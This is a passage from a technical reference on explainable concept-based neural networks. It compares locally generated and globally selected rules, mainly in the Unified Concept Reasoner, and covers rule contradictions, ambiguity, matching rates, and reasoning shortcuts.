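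The same test applies to networks with built-in rules, although the percentages do not. The rule DCR generates for an input always matches the network's output for that input, but it may not hold for other inputs. If DCR generates the rule *yellow* for a banana and correctly rejects a lemon, the rule is not globally consistent, because the lemon is also yellow.

Even a rule from CMR's rulebook can fail to be globally consistent. If the rulebook contains *banana ← yellow ∧ ¬round* and *banana ← soft ∧ ¬round*, the model can reject a long, hard, yellow fruit because the selector picks the second rule, which requires softness. The longer condition *yellow ∧ soft ∧ ¬round* is globally consistent because it makes both rules true, so the selector's choice doesn't matter. With a fixed rulebook and rounded concepts, a program can prove this consistency instead of searching for counterexamples.

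If two rules are globally consistent with the same model, they cannot give different classes to the same input, because the model would have to output both. They can still use different concepts and apply to different inputs.

### Local rules that contradict each other

Without this requirement, rules that are each correct for their own input can contradict one another. Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, trace the problem to how local explainers work. The explainer finds a rule that works in a neighbourhood of similar inputs but shows the user the rule without the neighbourhood, so the user may apply it too widely.

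Bobek and Mozolewski test for contradictions using the inputs closest to the one being explained. Two rules contradict each other if they give different classes and enough of the nearby inputs satisfy both. Suppose that among the ten nearest fruits, six satisfy *yellow → banana*, five satisfy *round → not a banana*, and three satisfy both. At least one rule applies to eight of the fruits, and both apply to three of those eight, so the overlap is 37.5%. The threshold is only 1%, so these rules contradict each other. They score a rule by averaging the overlap over its contradictions with neighbouring rules, giving more weight to contradictions between rules that use the same features. To reduce the contradictions, they add a condition to a rule that is too general, provided the rule still covers its own input.

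Bobek and Mozolewski tested this on six standard datasets with LUX, a local explainer that produces rules. The contradiction score fell by 5.7% to 13.5% depending on the dataset, averaging 10.6%, so most of the contradiction remained. The F1 score hardly changed (a relative gain of 0.12%), so contradictions can change without much effect on accuracy. They call this F1 score "fidelity", but they compute it against the true labels and not the model's outputs, so it does not measure how well the rules imitate the model.

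The method worked much better on data from a coal-mining machine, for which experts had already written rules. Bobek and Mozolewski left the experts' rules unchanged and narrowed only the LUX rules that contradicted them. The contradiction score fell by 69% and F1 rose by 15%. This test comes closest of theirs to comparing generated rules with a rulebook, because it checks separate local rules against a fixed list. However, experts, not the model, wrote that list, so the result is about agreement with expert knowledge.

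These contradictions can also arise in DCR, because its rules omit the condition that the network generated them for one particular input. The remedy is harder to apply there because narrowing a rule that a network evaluates can change the network's predictions, whereas narrowing a LUX rule changes only the explanation.

### Merging local explanations into one set of rules

*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) builds a global explanation of a network from many local ones. It starts with a method that marks which features were important for each prediction. For each class, CFIRE finds sets of features that are often important together and draws the smallest box of feature values around the inputs for which they were important. If the box includes too many inputs from other classes, a decision tree divides it. CFIRE then chooses a small number of boxes that cover the class. Each box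 is a rule, and CFIRE joins the rules for a class with "or".

Because CFIRE builds the rules for each class separately, an input can satisfy rules for more than one class. In an example about blood donors, the rule for class 0 requires an amount between 250 and 4,250. The rule for class 1 requires an amount between 1,250 and 8,500 and a recency between 1 and 4. A donor with an amount of 2,000 and a recency of 3 satisfies both. CFIRE then uses whichever rule was more accurate on the data it built the rules from.

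Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, measured how often an input is ambiguous, meaning that rules for at least two classes are true of it. They tested 700 small neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets, with three ways of finding the important features: KernelSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. The average share of ambiguous inputs ranged from 1.9% on a wine dataset with LIME to 88.4% on a radar dataset with KernelSHAP.

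Ambiguity was often high even when the rules imitated the network well. On a dataset of dried beans, the KernelSHAP version had an F1 score of 0.92, but 35.6% of inputs were ambiguous. On the HELOC credit data, the KernelSHAP and LIME versions both scored 0.87, but 79.3% of inputs were ambiguous with KernelSHAP and 30.2% with LIME. The score reflects the class CFIRE chooses after resolving the conflict, so it doesn't show whether another rule supported a different class.

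Some of the ambiguity came from unnecessary rules. Pruning only the rules that had never determined a prediction reduced ambiguity by an average of 21% for KernelSHAP, 9% for LIME and 5% for Integrated Gradients. When Müller and colleagues allowed a small loss of accuracy on the data used for pruning, the reductions were 47%, 32% and 32%, and F1 on new data fell by less than 0.1%. The effect varied widely between models, and on one artificial dataset 30% to 50% of inputs remained ambiguous.

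These rates are for CFIRE's boxes, but ambiguity can be counted the same way for built-in rules. A perfect rulebook for MNIST-addition has no ambiguity, because no pair of digits satisfies rules for two different sums. Merged DCR rules can be far more ambiguous. At the lowest temperature in Debot and Marra's experiment, two of the rules for the sum 3 together accepted every pair except 7+2. If the merged rules for each other sum accept the pairs that add up to it, at least 95 of the 100 pairs satisfy rules for two sums.

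### What the measures detect

Four measures can be used to compare two explanations. Fidelity is normally how often an explanation assigns the same class as the model, but it can also be calculated between two explanations. The accuracy gap is the difference between the shares of inputs that each explanation classifies correctly. Rule correspondence is the share of inputs for which the generated and selected rules match. Concept overlap is the number of concepts that both rules use, divided by the number that at least one uses.

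The table applies the measures to single pairs of rules, so the match column contains only yes or no. For the fruit, it assumes that all eight combinations are equally common and that the correct rule is *yellow ∧ ¬round*.

| Pair of rules | Same class | Accuracy gap | Literal match | Concept overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow ∧ ¬round; yellow | 6 of 8 | 25 points | no | 1 of 2 |
| yellow ∧ ¬round; yellow ∧ round | 4 of 8 | 50 points | no | 2 of 2 |
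| yellow; soft ∧ ¬round | 4 of 8 | 0 points | no | 0 of 3 |
| short and full rule for 1+2 | 100 of 100 | 0 points | no | 2 of 20 |

The accuracy gap is the least informative measure. *Yellow* and *soft ∧ ¬round* are each right about six of the eight fruits, but they make different mistakes and disagree on half of them. In general, if two classifiers have accuracies a and b, the share D of inputs on which they differ satisfies

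|a − b| ≤ D ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − b).

A large gap in accuracy between the two classifiers proves that they disagree, but a small gap proves agreement only if both are almost always right. Even then, it shows only that they usually predict the same class, possibly for different reasons.

In a real example, using data on blood donors, CFIRE's rules for the same network had an F1 score of 0.899 with LIME and 0.895 with Integrated Gradients. But the recency of the last donation appeared only in the rule for class 1 with LIME, and only in the rule for class 0 with Integrated Gradients.

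In a network with two heads, each head evaluates its own rule, so each rule can have perfect fidelity to its own head while the two heads predict different classes for the same input. A fidelity figure is therefore meaningful only if the reader knows which output the explanation is supposed to match.

Concept overlap detects differences that class comparisons miss. For CFIRE, Müller and colleagues measured a one-sided version of it, the share of features in the applicable rules that the local explanation also marked as important. On one breast cancer dataset, the rules based on LIME had an F1 score of 0.95, but the overlap was 0.35. The rules gave nearly the same classes as the network but mostly used features that LIME did not mark as important. Müller and colleagues also write that the overlap was always above 0.7 with Integrated Gradients, but their results include a value of 0.49 on this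 dataset.

However, overlap ignores the roles of the concepts. *Yellow ∧ ¬round* and *yellow ∧ round* overlap perfectly, although no fruit can satisfy both. Overlap also gives a very low score to the two equivalent rules for 1+2.

A literal match avoids all the false agreements in the table, but it rejects a stricter version of a rule, the rule's opposite and an equivalent rule with redundant conditions without distinguishing between them. A less strict version of rule correspondence would count two rules as matching if they had the same truth value for every valid combination of concepts. On MNIST-addition, this means checking 100 pairs of digits. For a CelebA model with 12 concepts, a computer can easily check all 4,096 combinations, but someone first has to decide which ones are valid, for example whether a bald person can have blond hair.

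## A network that gives both explanations, and how often they match

In 2024 Debot and Marra presented the Unified Concept Reasoner (UCR) at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision. UCR generates a rule for each input, as DCR does, and also selects one from a rulebook, as CMR does. Both rules explain the same input, and Debot and Marra measured how often the two rules match.

### Two heads that share a decoder

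For each class, UCR has a rulebook of rule embeddings and a decoder that turns any embedding into a rule. A neural network also computes an embedding from the input itself, the local embedding. UCR has two heads, and a user can take the prediction from either:

- The local head decodes the local embedding and evaluates the resulting rule on the concepts.
- The global head compares the local embedding with every embedding in the rulebook. It gives closer embeddings more weight and, like CMR, outputs the weighted average of the rules' values. The selected rule is the one with the nearest embedding.

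The similarity between a rulebook embedding and the local embedding is 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance between them. The rule's weight is proportional to e^(α × similarity), where the user sets α.

Real embeddings are long vectors, but this example uses only two numbers. Suppose the local embedding is (1.0, 0.4), and the rulebook contains *banana ← yellow ∧ ¬round* at (1.2, 0.5) and *banana ← soft ∧ ¬round* at (−0.8, 0.9). The squared distances are 0.05 and 3.49, so the similarities are 0.95 and 0.22. The nearer rule gets a weight of 0.67 with α = 1, and 0.97 with α = 5.

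In a larger rulebook, α has to be higher for the nearest rule to dominate. With 20 rules, the nearest one gets more than half the weight only if α is above about 2.9 (the natural logarithm of 19), even if its embedding coincides with the local one and all the others are far away. Below that value, the other 19 rules can together outweigh it, and the two heads can then give different classes even when the generated and selected rules are identical. Debot and Marra do not report the α they used.

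CMR's selector is a separate neural network, whereas UCR's has no weights of its own and selects a rule using only the distances. The rule UCR generates and the rule it selects are therefore not independent. If the network misplaces the local embedding, it generates a bad rule and may also select a bad one.

### A probabilistic version of DCR

UCR's training objective comes from treating DCR as an approximation of CMR, which requires the two models to evaluate rules in the same way. Debot and Marra therefore replace DCR's signs, relevances and fuzzy logic with CMR's role probabilities and product, and call this variant Probabilistic DCR. Each concept contributes the usual soft-rule term, p(I) + p(P) · c + p(N) · (1 − c), but the network computes the role probabilities from the input.

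Take the fruit with 0.9 for yellow, 0.2 for round and 0.7 for soft. Suppose yellow is positive with probability 0.9 and otherwise irrelevant, round is negative with probability 0.8 and otherwise irrelevant, and soft is certainly irrelevant. The factors are 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 for yellow, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 for round and 1 for soft. The rule's value is their product, about 0.76.

Both models now obtain a rule embedding, decode it into roles and evaluate the rule with the same formula. The only remaining difference is that probabilistic DCR computes the embedding from the input, while CMR takes it from the rulebook.

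### From a bound to a squared distance

Variational inference substitutes an easier probability distribution for one that is hard to work with, and keeps the two close. Here, generating an embedding replaces the harder step of selecting one from the rulebook.

Let θ stand for a rule embedding. Let p(θ | j) be the distribution of embeddings that belongs to rule j in the rulebook, and q(θ | x) the distribution that the network generates from the input. The probability that rule j gives the label y is an average over the embeddings of that rule:

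p(y | j, x) = ∫ p(θ | j) · p(y | θ, x) dθ.

Multiplying and dividing by q(θ | x) turns this into an average over generated embeddings:

p(y | j, x) = ∫ q(θ | x) · [ p(θ | j) · p(y | θ, x) / q(θ | x) ] dθ.

Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For example, the logarithm of the average of 0.9 and 0.5 is −0.36, while the average of their logarithms is −0.40. Taking logarithms therefore gives a lower bound:

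log p(y | j, x) ≥ E[ log p(y | θ, x) ] − KL( q(θ | x) ‖ p(θ | j) ).

E is the average over embeddings drawn from q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. To make the right-hand side large, the network has to generate rules that give the correct label and have embeddings similar to those of rule j.

Probabilistic DCR has no rulebook for its generated rules to resemble, so Debot and Marra drop the divergence there and keep only the reward for correct labels. They call the result a partial estimate of the bound. It is no longer a true lower bound, because removing a penalty makes the right-hand side larger. For example, suppose rule j has a value of 0.5, the generated rule has a value of 0.9 and the divergence is 1. With the divergence, the right-hand side is log 0.9 − 1 = −1.11, which is below log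 0.5 = −0.69, as a lower bound should be. Without the divergence, it is −0.11, which is too high.

UCR keeps the divergence. CMR stores each rule as a single point, and the divergence from a spread-out distribution to a single point is infinite. The researchers therefore treat both distributions as normal distributions with fixed spreads, centred on the local embedding a and on the rulebook embedding bⱼ. For one coordinate of the embeddings, the divergence is

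KL = log(σₚ / σ_q) − ½ + ( σ_q² + (a − bⱼ)² ) / (2σₚ²),

where σₚ and σ_q are the spreads of p and q. Training cannot change the spreads, so only (a − bⱼ)² matters. Adding up all the coordinates and leaving out the constants gives

β · ‖a − bⱼ‖²,

the squared distance between the two embeddings times a factor β, which the user sets. Minimising the divergence thus means pulling the embeddings together.

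UCR also approximates the average over all the embeddings that q could produce by decoding only a, the embedding at the centre of q. The final objective is therefore inspired by the bound but does not strictly follow it.

### What the objective rewards

Debot and Marra insert this result into CMR's training objective. For one input and one class, UCR then maximises

Σⱼ p(j | x) · exp( β₁ · [ log p(y | a, c) − β‖a − bⱼ‖² ] ) · Rⱼ^y.

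Here c stands for the true concept values, β₁ is a weight that the user sets, and Rⱼ is CMR's prototype term, which is high if rule j describes the example in detail. The exponent y is 1 for a true label and 0 for a false one, so the prototype term applies only to true labels.

The accuracy of the generated rule does not depend on j, so it can be taken out of the sum. The logarithm of the objective is then

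β₁ · log p(y | a, c) + log Σⱼ p(j | x) · exp( −β₁β‖a − bⱼ‖² ) · Rⱼ^y.

Written this way, the formula shows that only the generated rule is directly rewarded for giving the correct label. The rules in the rulebook become accurate only by staying close to accurate generated rules and, for true labels, by describing the examples. In CMR, by contrast, the rulebook rules themselves have to give the correct label.

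(In the text and on their poster, the researchers describe the prototype term as a way to make the generated rules specific, but the formula applies it to the rulebook. The squared distance should carry its effect from one to the other in either case.)

Training can move either the local embedding or the rulebook embedding towards the other. If one rulebook embedding serves several groups of inputs, minimising the squared distances pulls it towards the average of their local embeddings.

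UCR also needs less adjustment than its predecessors. It works without CMR's repeated resets of the selector, and the user sets the number of rules instead of DCR's temperature.

### Why the nearest embedding can give a different rule

Training compares embeddings rather than the decoded rules that a reader would compare. The decoder divides the embedding space into regions, one for each rule it can produce, and crossing a boundary changes at least one role. Two very close embeddings can therefore decode to different rules if a boundary lies between them.

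Suppose the decoder gives "soft" a probability of 0.48 for irrelevant, 0.45 for positive and 0.07 for negative at the local embedding, and 0.46, 0.47 and 0.07 at a nearby rulebook embedding. The probabilities are almost the same, but the generated rule leaves softness out and the selected rule requires it. With 20 concepts, a change like this in any one of their roles makes the rules differ.

The nearest embedding may also be far away, because the global head always has one, even for an input unlike anything the rulebook covers.

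The global head can select a different rule even when the rulebook contains the generated one. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, and the decoder produces *yellow* below 0 and *soft* above 0. The local embedding is −0.1, so the generated rule is *yellow*. The rulebook has embeddings at −1.5, which decodes to *yellow*, and at 0.2, which decodes to *soft*. The global head selects *soft* because 0.2 is nearer to −0.1. Debot and Marra write that the nearest rule is "ideally" the most similar one, but the architecture does not guarantee this.

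### A distance that guarantees the same rule

The researchers leave mathematical bounds on the match between the two rules to future work. This reference adds a simple sufficient condition of its own.

Let the decoder give each concept three scores, one per role, and choose the role with the highest score. Assume the following:

- At one of the two embeddings, the highest score for every concept leads the other two by at least m.
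- Every score is L-Lipschitz, which means that moving the embedding by a distance d changes the score by at most L · d.

If the local and rulebook embeddings are less than m/(2L) apart, both decode to the same rule. Moving from one to the other changes each score by less than m/2, which is too little to erase a lead of m, so every concept keeps its role.

For example, with m = 0.4 and L = 2, any distance below 0.1 is safe. The least certain concept determines m, so if 19 concepts have a lead of 0.4 and the last has a lead of 0.02, the safe distance falls to 0.005.

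After training, one could compute m for each rule in the rulebook. This would define a ball around each rulebook embedding, and any input whose local embedding falls inside that ball would get exactly that rule. For a single input, it is easier to decode both embeddings and compare the results, but the condition also covers untested inputs.

The condition needs a finite L. Debot and colleagues report that CMR's decoder has one hidden layer with ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an output layer. Such a network always has a finite L, and multiplying the largest factors by which its layers can stretch a distance gives an upper limit for L. That limit is often much too high, which would make the guaranteed balls very small. Debot and Marra specify only that UCR's decoder is a neural network.

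The condition also shows why a small distance means little by itself. Dividing every embedding by 10 and multiplying the weights of the decoder's first layer by 10 leaves all the rules unchanged. The squared distances fall to a hundredth of their former size, but L becomes ten times larger, so the safe distance shrinks as much as the actual one. Training could therefore reduce the penalty without making any more rules match. (The selector limits this, since it gives almost equal weight to all the rules if their embeddings are all close to the local one.)

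Failing the condition does not mean that the rules differ. Two embeddings can be far apart and still lie in the same region.

### The accuracy of the two heads

Debot and Marra tested UCR on MNIST-addition with rounded concept values and three runs per setting. Accuracy on the training data, in per cent, depended heavily on the size of the rulebook for one head but not for the other:

| Rules per sum | Local head | Global head | Difference |
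|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9 | 13.3 | 86.6 points |
| 20 | 99.9 | 98.0 | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 99.9 | 97.6 | 2.3 points |

Debot and Marra's poster reports test accuracies of 97.8% for the local head, 95.7% for the global head and 97.5% for CMR. The poster does not state the rulebook size, but its rates of matching rules are the same as those of the paper's 20-rule model. The local head is about as accurate as CMR, but the global head, which offers the same kind of explanation as CMR, is almost two percentage points less accurate. This would make sense if the lack of a direct reward for correct labels lowers the rulebook's accuracy.

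The failure with two rules per sum needs explaining, because two correct full rules per sum would cover 36 of the 100 digit pairs, well above 13.3%. Sums 0 and 18 each have one pair, and the other 17 sums have at least two.

In the model with only one rule per sum, the rule for the sum 3 negates all 20 concepts. Every image shows some digit, so this rule is never true, and the global head can never output 3.

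The training objective may explain how this happens. Four pairs share one embedding, and "the first digit is 1" is true for one of them and false for three. Marking the concept as irrelevant gives a factor of 0.5 in the prototype term for every pair. Making it negative with probability 0.75 and positive with probability 0.25 gives factors of 0.75 for three pairs and 0.25 for the other. Their geometric mean is higher, about 0.57. Rounding then makes the role "negative", and the same happens to every other digit that occurs in the four pairs. The squared distance probably has the same effect, since the average of the four local embeddings may well decode to the majority role for each concept. In CMR the reward for correct labels works against such a rule, but in UCR that reward applies to the generated rule instead.

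With two rules per sum, the same problem should affect sums that many pairs can produce. Debot and Marra show that the two rules for the sum 3, one for 1+2 and one for 2+1, were correct. If the rules were also correct for the other sums with at most four pairs (0 to 2 and 15 to 18) and useless for the rest, the global head would get 14 of the 100 pairs right. This is close to the measured 13.3%, but they print the rules only for the sum 3, so the explanation is a guess.

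With 20 rules per sum, the global head selected only the four correct rules for the sum 3. With 50, it also selected a fifth rule for at least one pair that adds up to 3. That rule requires the first digit to be 2 and negates every other concept, including all ten for the second digit, so no valid pair satisfies it.

Debot and Marra conclude that a user can tune the rulebook by comparing the two heads' accuracy on the training data. This improves on DCR, whose accuracy was similar whether its rules were good or bad. A large difference shows that the rulebook does not reproduce what the local head does. A small difference is weaker evidence that the rules are good, because both heads could use the same meaningless rules. If both used only the empty rule for "yes" and an always-false rule for "no", they could match every time and be perfectly accurate. Only the prototype term discourages this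 solution.

### How often the rules matched

Using 20 rules per sum, Debot and Marra compared the generated rule with the selected rule on the test data, separately for true and false labels. For the pair 1+2, the label is true for the sum 3 and false for the other 18 sums. The standard deviations are over the three runs.

| Label | Rule correspondence |
|---|---|
| True | 98.86% ± 0.25 |
| False | 74.21% ± 2.01 |

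When the answer is correct, the two heads therefore nearly always give the same rule for why it was "3", differing in about one case in 88. Their rules for why the answer was not "4" differ in about one case in four.

The average share of matching rules per input is therefore

(1 × 98.86 + 18 × 74.21) / 19 ≈ 75.5%.

On average, about 4.7 of the 19 pairs of rules differ (18 × 0.2579 + 1 × 0.0114), so for a typical input the two heads give different rules for four or five sums.

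The calculation is approximate because it gives all 19 sums equal weight, although some occur more often. This should make little difference, since each label is false for at least 90% of the pairs, so the sums carry nearly equal weight in the false cases. The true labels are less evenly spread but account for only one rule pair in 19.

The average also does not show how many inputs have complete agreement. All 19 rules could match for about three quarters of the inputs, with the mismatches concentrated in the rest, or every input could have some mismatches.

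The two heads agree on the class far more often than on the rule. They are right on 97.8% and 95.7% of the test inputs, so both must be right on at least 93.5%, where they give the same 19 answers. They give different answers on between 2.1% and 6.5% of inputs, so most of the mismatched rules must belong to inputs that both heads classify the same way.

### Why false labels produce more mismatches

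Debot and Marra plotted the embeddings for the sum 3, using principal component analysis to reduce them to two dimensions. For pairs that add up to 3, the local embeddings form separate clusters, one for each generated rule, and each cluster has its own rulebook embeddings nearby. For the remaining pairs, the local embeddings also form clusters, but some have no rulebook embedding of their own. The nearest rulebook embedding then belongs to a different cluster and may decode to a different rule. The plots show only two dimensions, so embeddings that look close together may be further apart in the others.

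The plots show where the mismatches come from but not why training leaves those clusters uncovered. This is probably because a false label barely restricts which rule the network can use. Of the 3.5 billion possible rules, only about a million are true for a given pair of digits. If the label is true, the generated rule must be one of that million, and the prototype term favours the single rule that describes the pair completely. If the label is false, more than 99.9% of possible rules give the correct answer, and the prototype term does not apply.

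Small differences between rules also matter less when the label is false. For example, the full rule for 1+2 conflicts with the pair 4+5 on four concepts, because it requires a 1 and a 2, which the pair lacks, and forbids the 4 and the 5 it contains. Changing any one role leaves at least three conflicts, so the rule is still false and the answer still correct. When the rule is applied to the pair 1+2, reversing any one role makes the rule false and the answer wrong.

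The squared distance still pulls the embeddings together for false labels, but it seems too weak on its own to make the rules identical. A complete match is possible in principle because the network could place the local embedding for 4+5 exactly on the rulebook embedding for 1+2. The 74.21% figure therefore reflects how this model trained, not a limit of the design.

### What one benchmark can establish

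Debot and Marra call their experiments preliminary and say UCR needs testing on more realistic datasets. MNIST-addition is an unusually favourable case for agreement on true labels, because its concepts contain everything the task needs, the encoder recognises them almost perfectly, and each pair of digits has its own full rule. The researchers also note that the prototype term gives UCR and CMR a strong advantage on this benchmark.

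On other data, inputs with different concept values often have to share a rule. If the rulebook has room for only one banana rule, it might contain *yellow ∧ ¬round*, while the local head could generate *yellow ∧ ¬round ∧ soft* for a soft banana. The squared distance discourages such mismatches, but nobody has measured how well it prevents them on photographs of faces or on restaurant reviews. Matching rates are also available only for 20 rules per sum, so how they change with the size of the rulebook is unknown.

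The results also do not show how the mismatched rules differ, which is a more basic gap. The paper does not define "correspond" further, but the natural reading is that two rules correspond only if every concept has the same role in both. Mismatched rules could then behave identically on every valid pair, or they could describe different digits, such as 1+2 and 0+3.

The rate for false labels is compatible with either kind. If each of the 20 roles had an independent 1.5% chance of differing, about 74% of the rules would match completely, and most mismatched rules would differ in a single role. The same rate would result if a quarter of the rules had nothing in common. Counting the roles that differ would show which kind occurred, as would checking which mismatched rules behave alike on the 100 valid pairs.

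As of October 2026, no one seems to have replicated the experiment or measured rule correspondence in another model. The closest later work from the same group is H-CMR, presented in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, which does not cite UCR. H-CMR has no second head that generates rules, so there is no generated rule to compare with the selected one.

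## What follows when the two explanations differ

Suppose a bank decides on loans with a two-headed network like UCR. One applicant has a temporary job, a low income, little debt and no past default. Both heads reject her, but each has used a different rule for approval:

- The local head generated *approve ← permanent job ∧ ¬high debt*.
- The global head selected *approve ← high income ∧ ¬past default*.

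Both rules are false for her, so each correctly explains why its own head rejected her. The first suggests that she needs a permanent job, and the second that she needs a higher income. If the bank uses the local head but shows her the selected rule, she could spend a year raising her income in the same temporary job and then be rejected again.

### Whether disagreement is a fault

The argument that the disagreement is a fault has three premises: people act on the rule they see, different rules imply different ways to change the outcome, and only one head makes the prediction. If all three are true, the other head's rule can mislead people about how to change the outcome.

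Loan applicants probably act on such rules, but not every reader does. A developer looking for a bug, for example, benefits from seeing how the two rules differ. Debot and Marra ran no user study, so their results do not show what readers do with two rules or whether they notice a conflict. The effect on readers also depends heavily on how the rules are presented. In UCR, the user chooses which head makes the prediction, so the bank knows which rule to show.

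Each rule is also faithful to its own head, so neither explanation is false. In the example, the bank made the mistake by showing the wrong one. But if the local head makes the decisions, the rulebook describes a classifier that the bank does not use, and the one applied to the applicant has no global explanation.

A more general defence is that an outcome can have several sufficient reasons, but this works only if each rule is sufficient for the head in use. In a model that joins its rules by "or", the applicant could get her loan by satisfying either approval rule. Neither head of UCR joins the two rules this way. The local head evaluates only the rule it generates, so satisfying the selected rule does not guarantee her the loan.

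Even the rule from the right head may not show how to change the outcome. Barbiero and colleagues present DCR as a source of counterfactual explanations, which identify a change that would reverse the prediction. But when the applicant returns with a permanent job, DCR, or the local head of UCR, may generate a new rule that also requires a high income. The bank can test its advice by changing the entry on her form and running the network again. With photographs, the same test requires a picture of the changed object, which may not exist.

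The remaining objection is that any false rule gives the right output for a rejected class, which is probably why UCR's rules matched far less often for false labels than for true ones. These mismatches don't reduce accuracy, but the applicant wants to know what to change, and different false rules give her different answers. People who are rejected have the most use for an explanation, and UCR's rules match least often in their cases.

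A bank could make "reject" a class with its own rules, so that a rejected applicant also gets a rule that is true for her. UCR's prototype term would then apply to that rule too. This might raise the match rate, but the published experiments do not include such a case.

### Guarantees that cover only one head

Disagreement matters more when someone relies on a proof. Suppose a user has verified the rulebook for "apple" and found that every rule contains ¬blue:

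apple ← red ∧ round ∧ ¬blue
apple ← green ∧ round ∧ ¬blue

It can be proved that the global head never classifies a fruit as an apple if the encoder marks it as blue, whichever rule the head selects. In one example, the network receives a red, round fruit with a blue patch. The local head generates *apple ← red ∧ round*, which is true for this fruit, and classifies it as an apple. The proof is still correct, but it covers only the global head.

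The proof does not cover the local head, even if the match rate in tests is high. The two rules could match for every fruit in the test set and still differ for the first blue one, because the network generates a new rule for that fruit.

A weaker requirement than a match also preserves the guarantee. If the generated rule contains all the conditions of some rule in the rulebook, it can be true only when that rule is true, so the verified property holds. *Red ∧ round ∧ soft ∧ ¬blue* passes this test and *red ∧ round* fails it. A program can run the test on each input and use the global head whenever the generated rule fails. Assuming rounded rules and concepts, this works for properties that limit what can count as an apple, but not for those that require certain fruit to count as apples, because a stricter rule may reject that fruit.

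Guarantees can also fail to carry over from single explanations to a global one. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, studied a simple type of graph network that can, for example, sort scientific papers by topic. To classify a paper, the network uses the words in that paper and in others up to two citation links away. Each word adds a fixed amount to each topic's score, so it is easy to prove that a few words are sufficient for the prediction.

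Suppose four words are present, and they contribute +4, +2, −1 and −2 to the predicted topic's lead over its only rival. The first word is sufficient if the prediction holds in the worst case, where the +2 word is deleted and the two negative words remain. The lead is then 4 − 1 − 2 = 1, so the prediction holds and the first word alone explains it.

The certificate covers deleting words but not adding them. A new word that contributed −2 would turn the lead of 1 into −1. Cavalcante and Rocha say the guarantee holds whatever values all the other entries take, but their formula accounts only for the words that are present.

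To get global rules, the researchers record which words appear in each paper's explanation and how many links away each word is. They then train a decision tree to predict the network's output from these records, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. The researchers state that these global rules carry no explicit certificate of sufficiency. The rules gave the same class as the network for 83.5% of test papers in the Citeseer dataset, 90.7% in Cora and 99.9% in PubMed, and for all nodes tested in an artificial graph. On Citeseer, the rules differ from the network's output for about one test paper in six, although each paper's own explanation has a certificate.

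The certificate is lost because the rule records only a word and its distance, while the word's contribution depends on how the papers are linked. A word that determines the topic of one paper may contribute little in another. The fidelity figures also need careful interpretation, because the rules are applied to the local explanations, which already depend on the class the network predicted. To apply the rules to a new paper, a reader must first run the network and compute that paper's explanation.

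### Agreement without correctness

Agreement between the two explanations can be misleading. UCR's heads share a concept encoder and a rule decoder, so they can make the same error. Suppose the encoder misreads the 1 in the pair 1+2 as a 7. Both heads can then use the same full rule for 7+2 and answer 9 instead of 3. This is probably the most common type of error on the benchmark, since CMR made no errors there when given the true concepts.

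A more serious shared error occurs when a concept has the wrong meaning throughout. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews such reasoning shortcuts, in which a model predicts the right labels from concepts that do not mean what their names suggest. In the paper's example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network can learn a "red light" concept that is active for both. The car then stops whenever it should, but when it stops for a pedestrian, the network's explanation is that the light was red.

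Two heads that use this concept would agree on the wrong explanation. The mistake becomes visible only when the difference matters, for example if a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is present. The mistake also weakens formal verification, because a proof that the car always stops for the concept "pedestrian" does not show that it stops for people.

Reasoning shortcuts arise when training provides labels for the classes but not for the concepts, and some tasks allow far more of them than others. Suppose the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, the correct rule is fixed, and the same encoder reads both images. The encoder can read every digit as any digit of the same parity, or every digit as any digit of the opposite parity, and the labels will still all be right. That gives 2 × 5¹⁰, or almost 20 million, ways to read the ten digits,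 only one of which is correct. If the task is to predict the sum itself, only the correct reading works, because two images of the digit *d* must add up to 2*d*.

A network that also learns its rules has more ways to go wrong. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, trained on the parity task with one kind of pair missing, in which an even digit comes before an odd one. In their example of a possible shortcut, a network reduces each digit to "odd" or "even" and takes the difference. As a rule, this would be

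odd sum ← first digit odd ∧ ¬second digit odd.

The rule is right for every training pair but wrong for 2+3. Both heads of a network like UCR could learn this rule and agree on every input, including those they get wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues found that common remedies for shortcuts often fail when a model learns both the concepts and the rules.

Concept labels, which UCR had in its experiments, provide considerable protection, but not a guarantee. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, point out that even a concept trained on labels for "has stripes" may respond to the background or to some other texture. Their model therefore predicts concepts by comparing parts of an image with learned example images. If only two examples count as red, "red" means "looks like the first or the second", and a user can look at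 both and relabel or remove one that shows something else. The method requires an additional network to divide each image into parts and a person to inspect the examples, but it shows what the concepts in the rules refer to, which comparing two rules cannot do.

### Networks that contradict their own explanations

Research on graph networks shows that an explanation can be unstable even when a network has only one head. A self-explaining graph network scores each edge of a graph, such as a bond in a molecule, between 0 and 1. It then predicts the class from the graph weighted by these scores, which is also the explanation. If the weighted graph contains what the network relied on, the network should give the same explanation when it receives that graph as input.

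Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, examined four representative designs and found that a second pass often changes the explanation, dropping edges that the first pass selected or adding new ones. Most of the changes affect edges that reference explanations mark as unimportant, while the important edges remain fairly stable. This happens because an edge's score depends partly on its surroundings. The first pass reduces the weights of neighbouring edges, so the second pass scores the same edge in a different context.

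They use the disagreement to correct the explanation. If an edge has the scores m₁ and m₂ in the two passes, its corrected score is

max(0, (1 − η · |m₁ − m₂|) · m₁),

where the user sets η. Suppose an important bond scores 0.80 both times, and an unimportant one scores 0.85 and then 0.45. The first pass ranks them in the wrong order. With η = 1, the important bond keeps its 0.80 and the other falls to 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51, which corrects the ranking.

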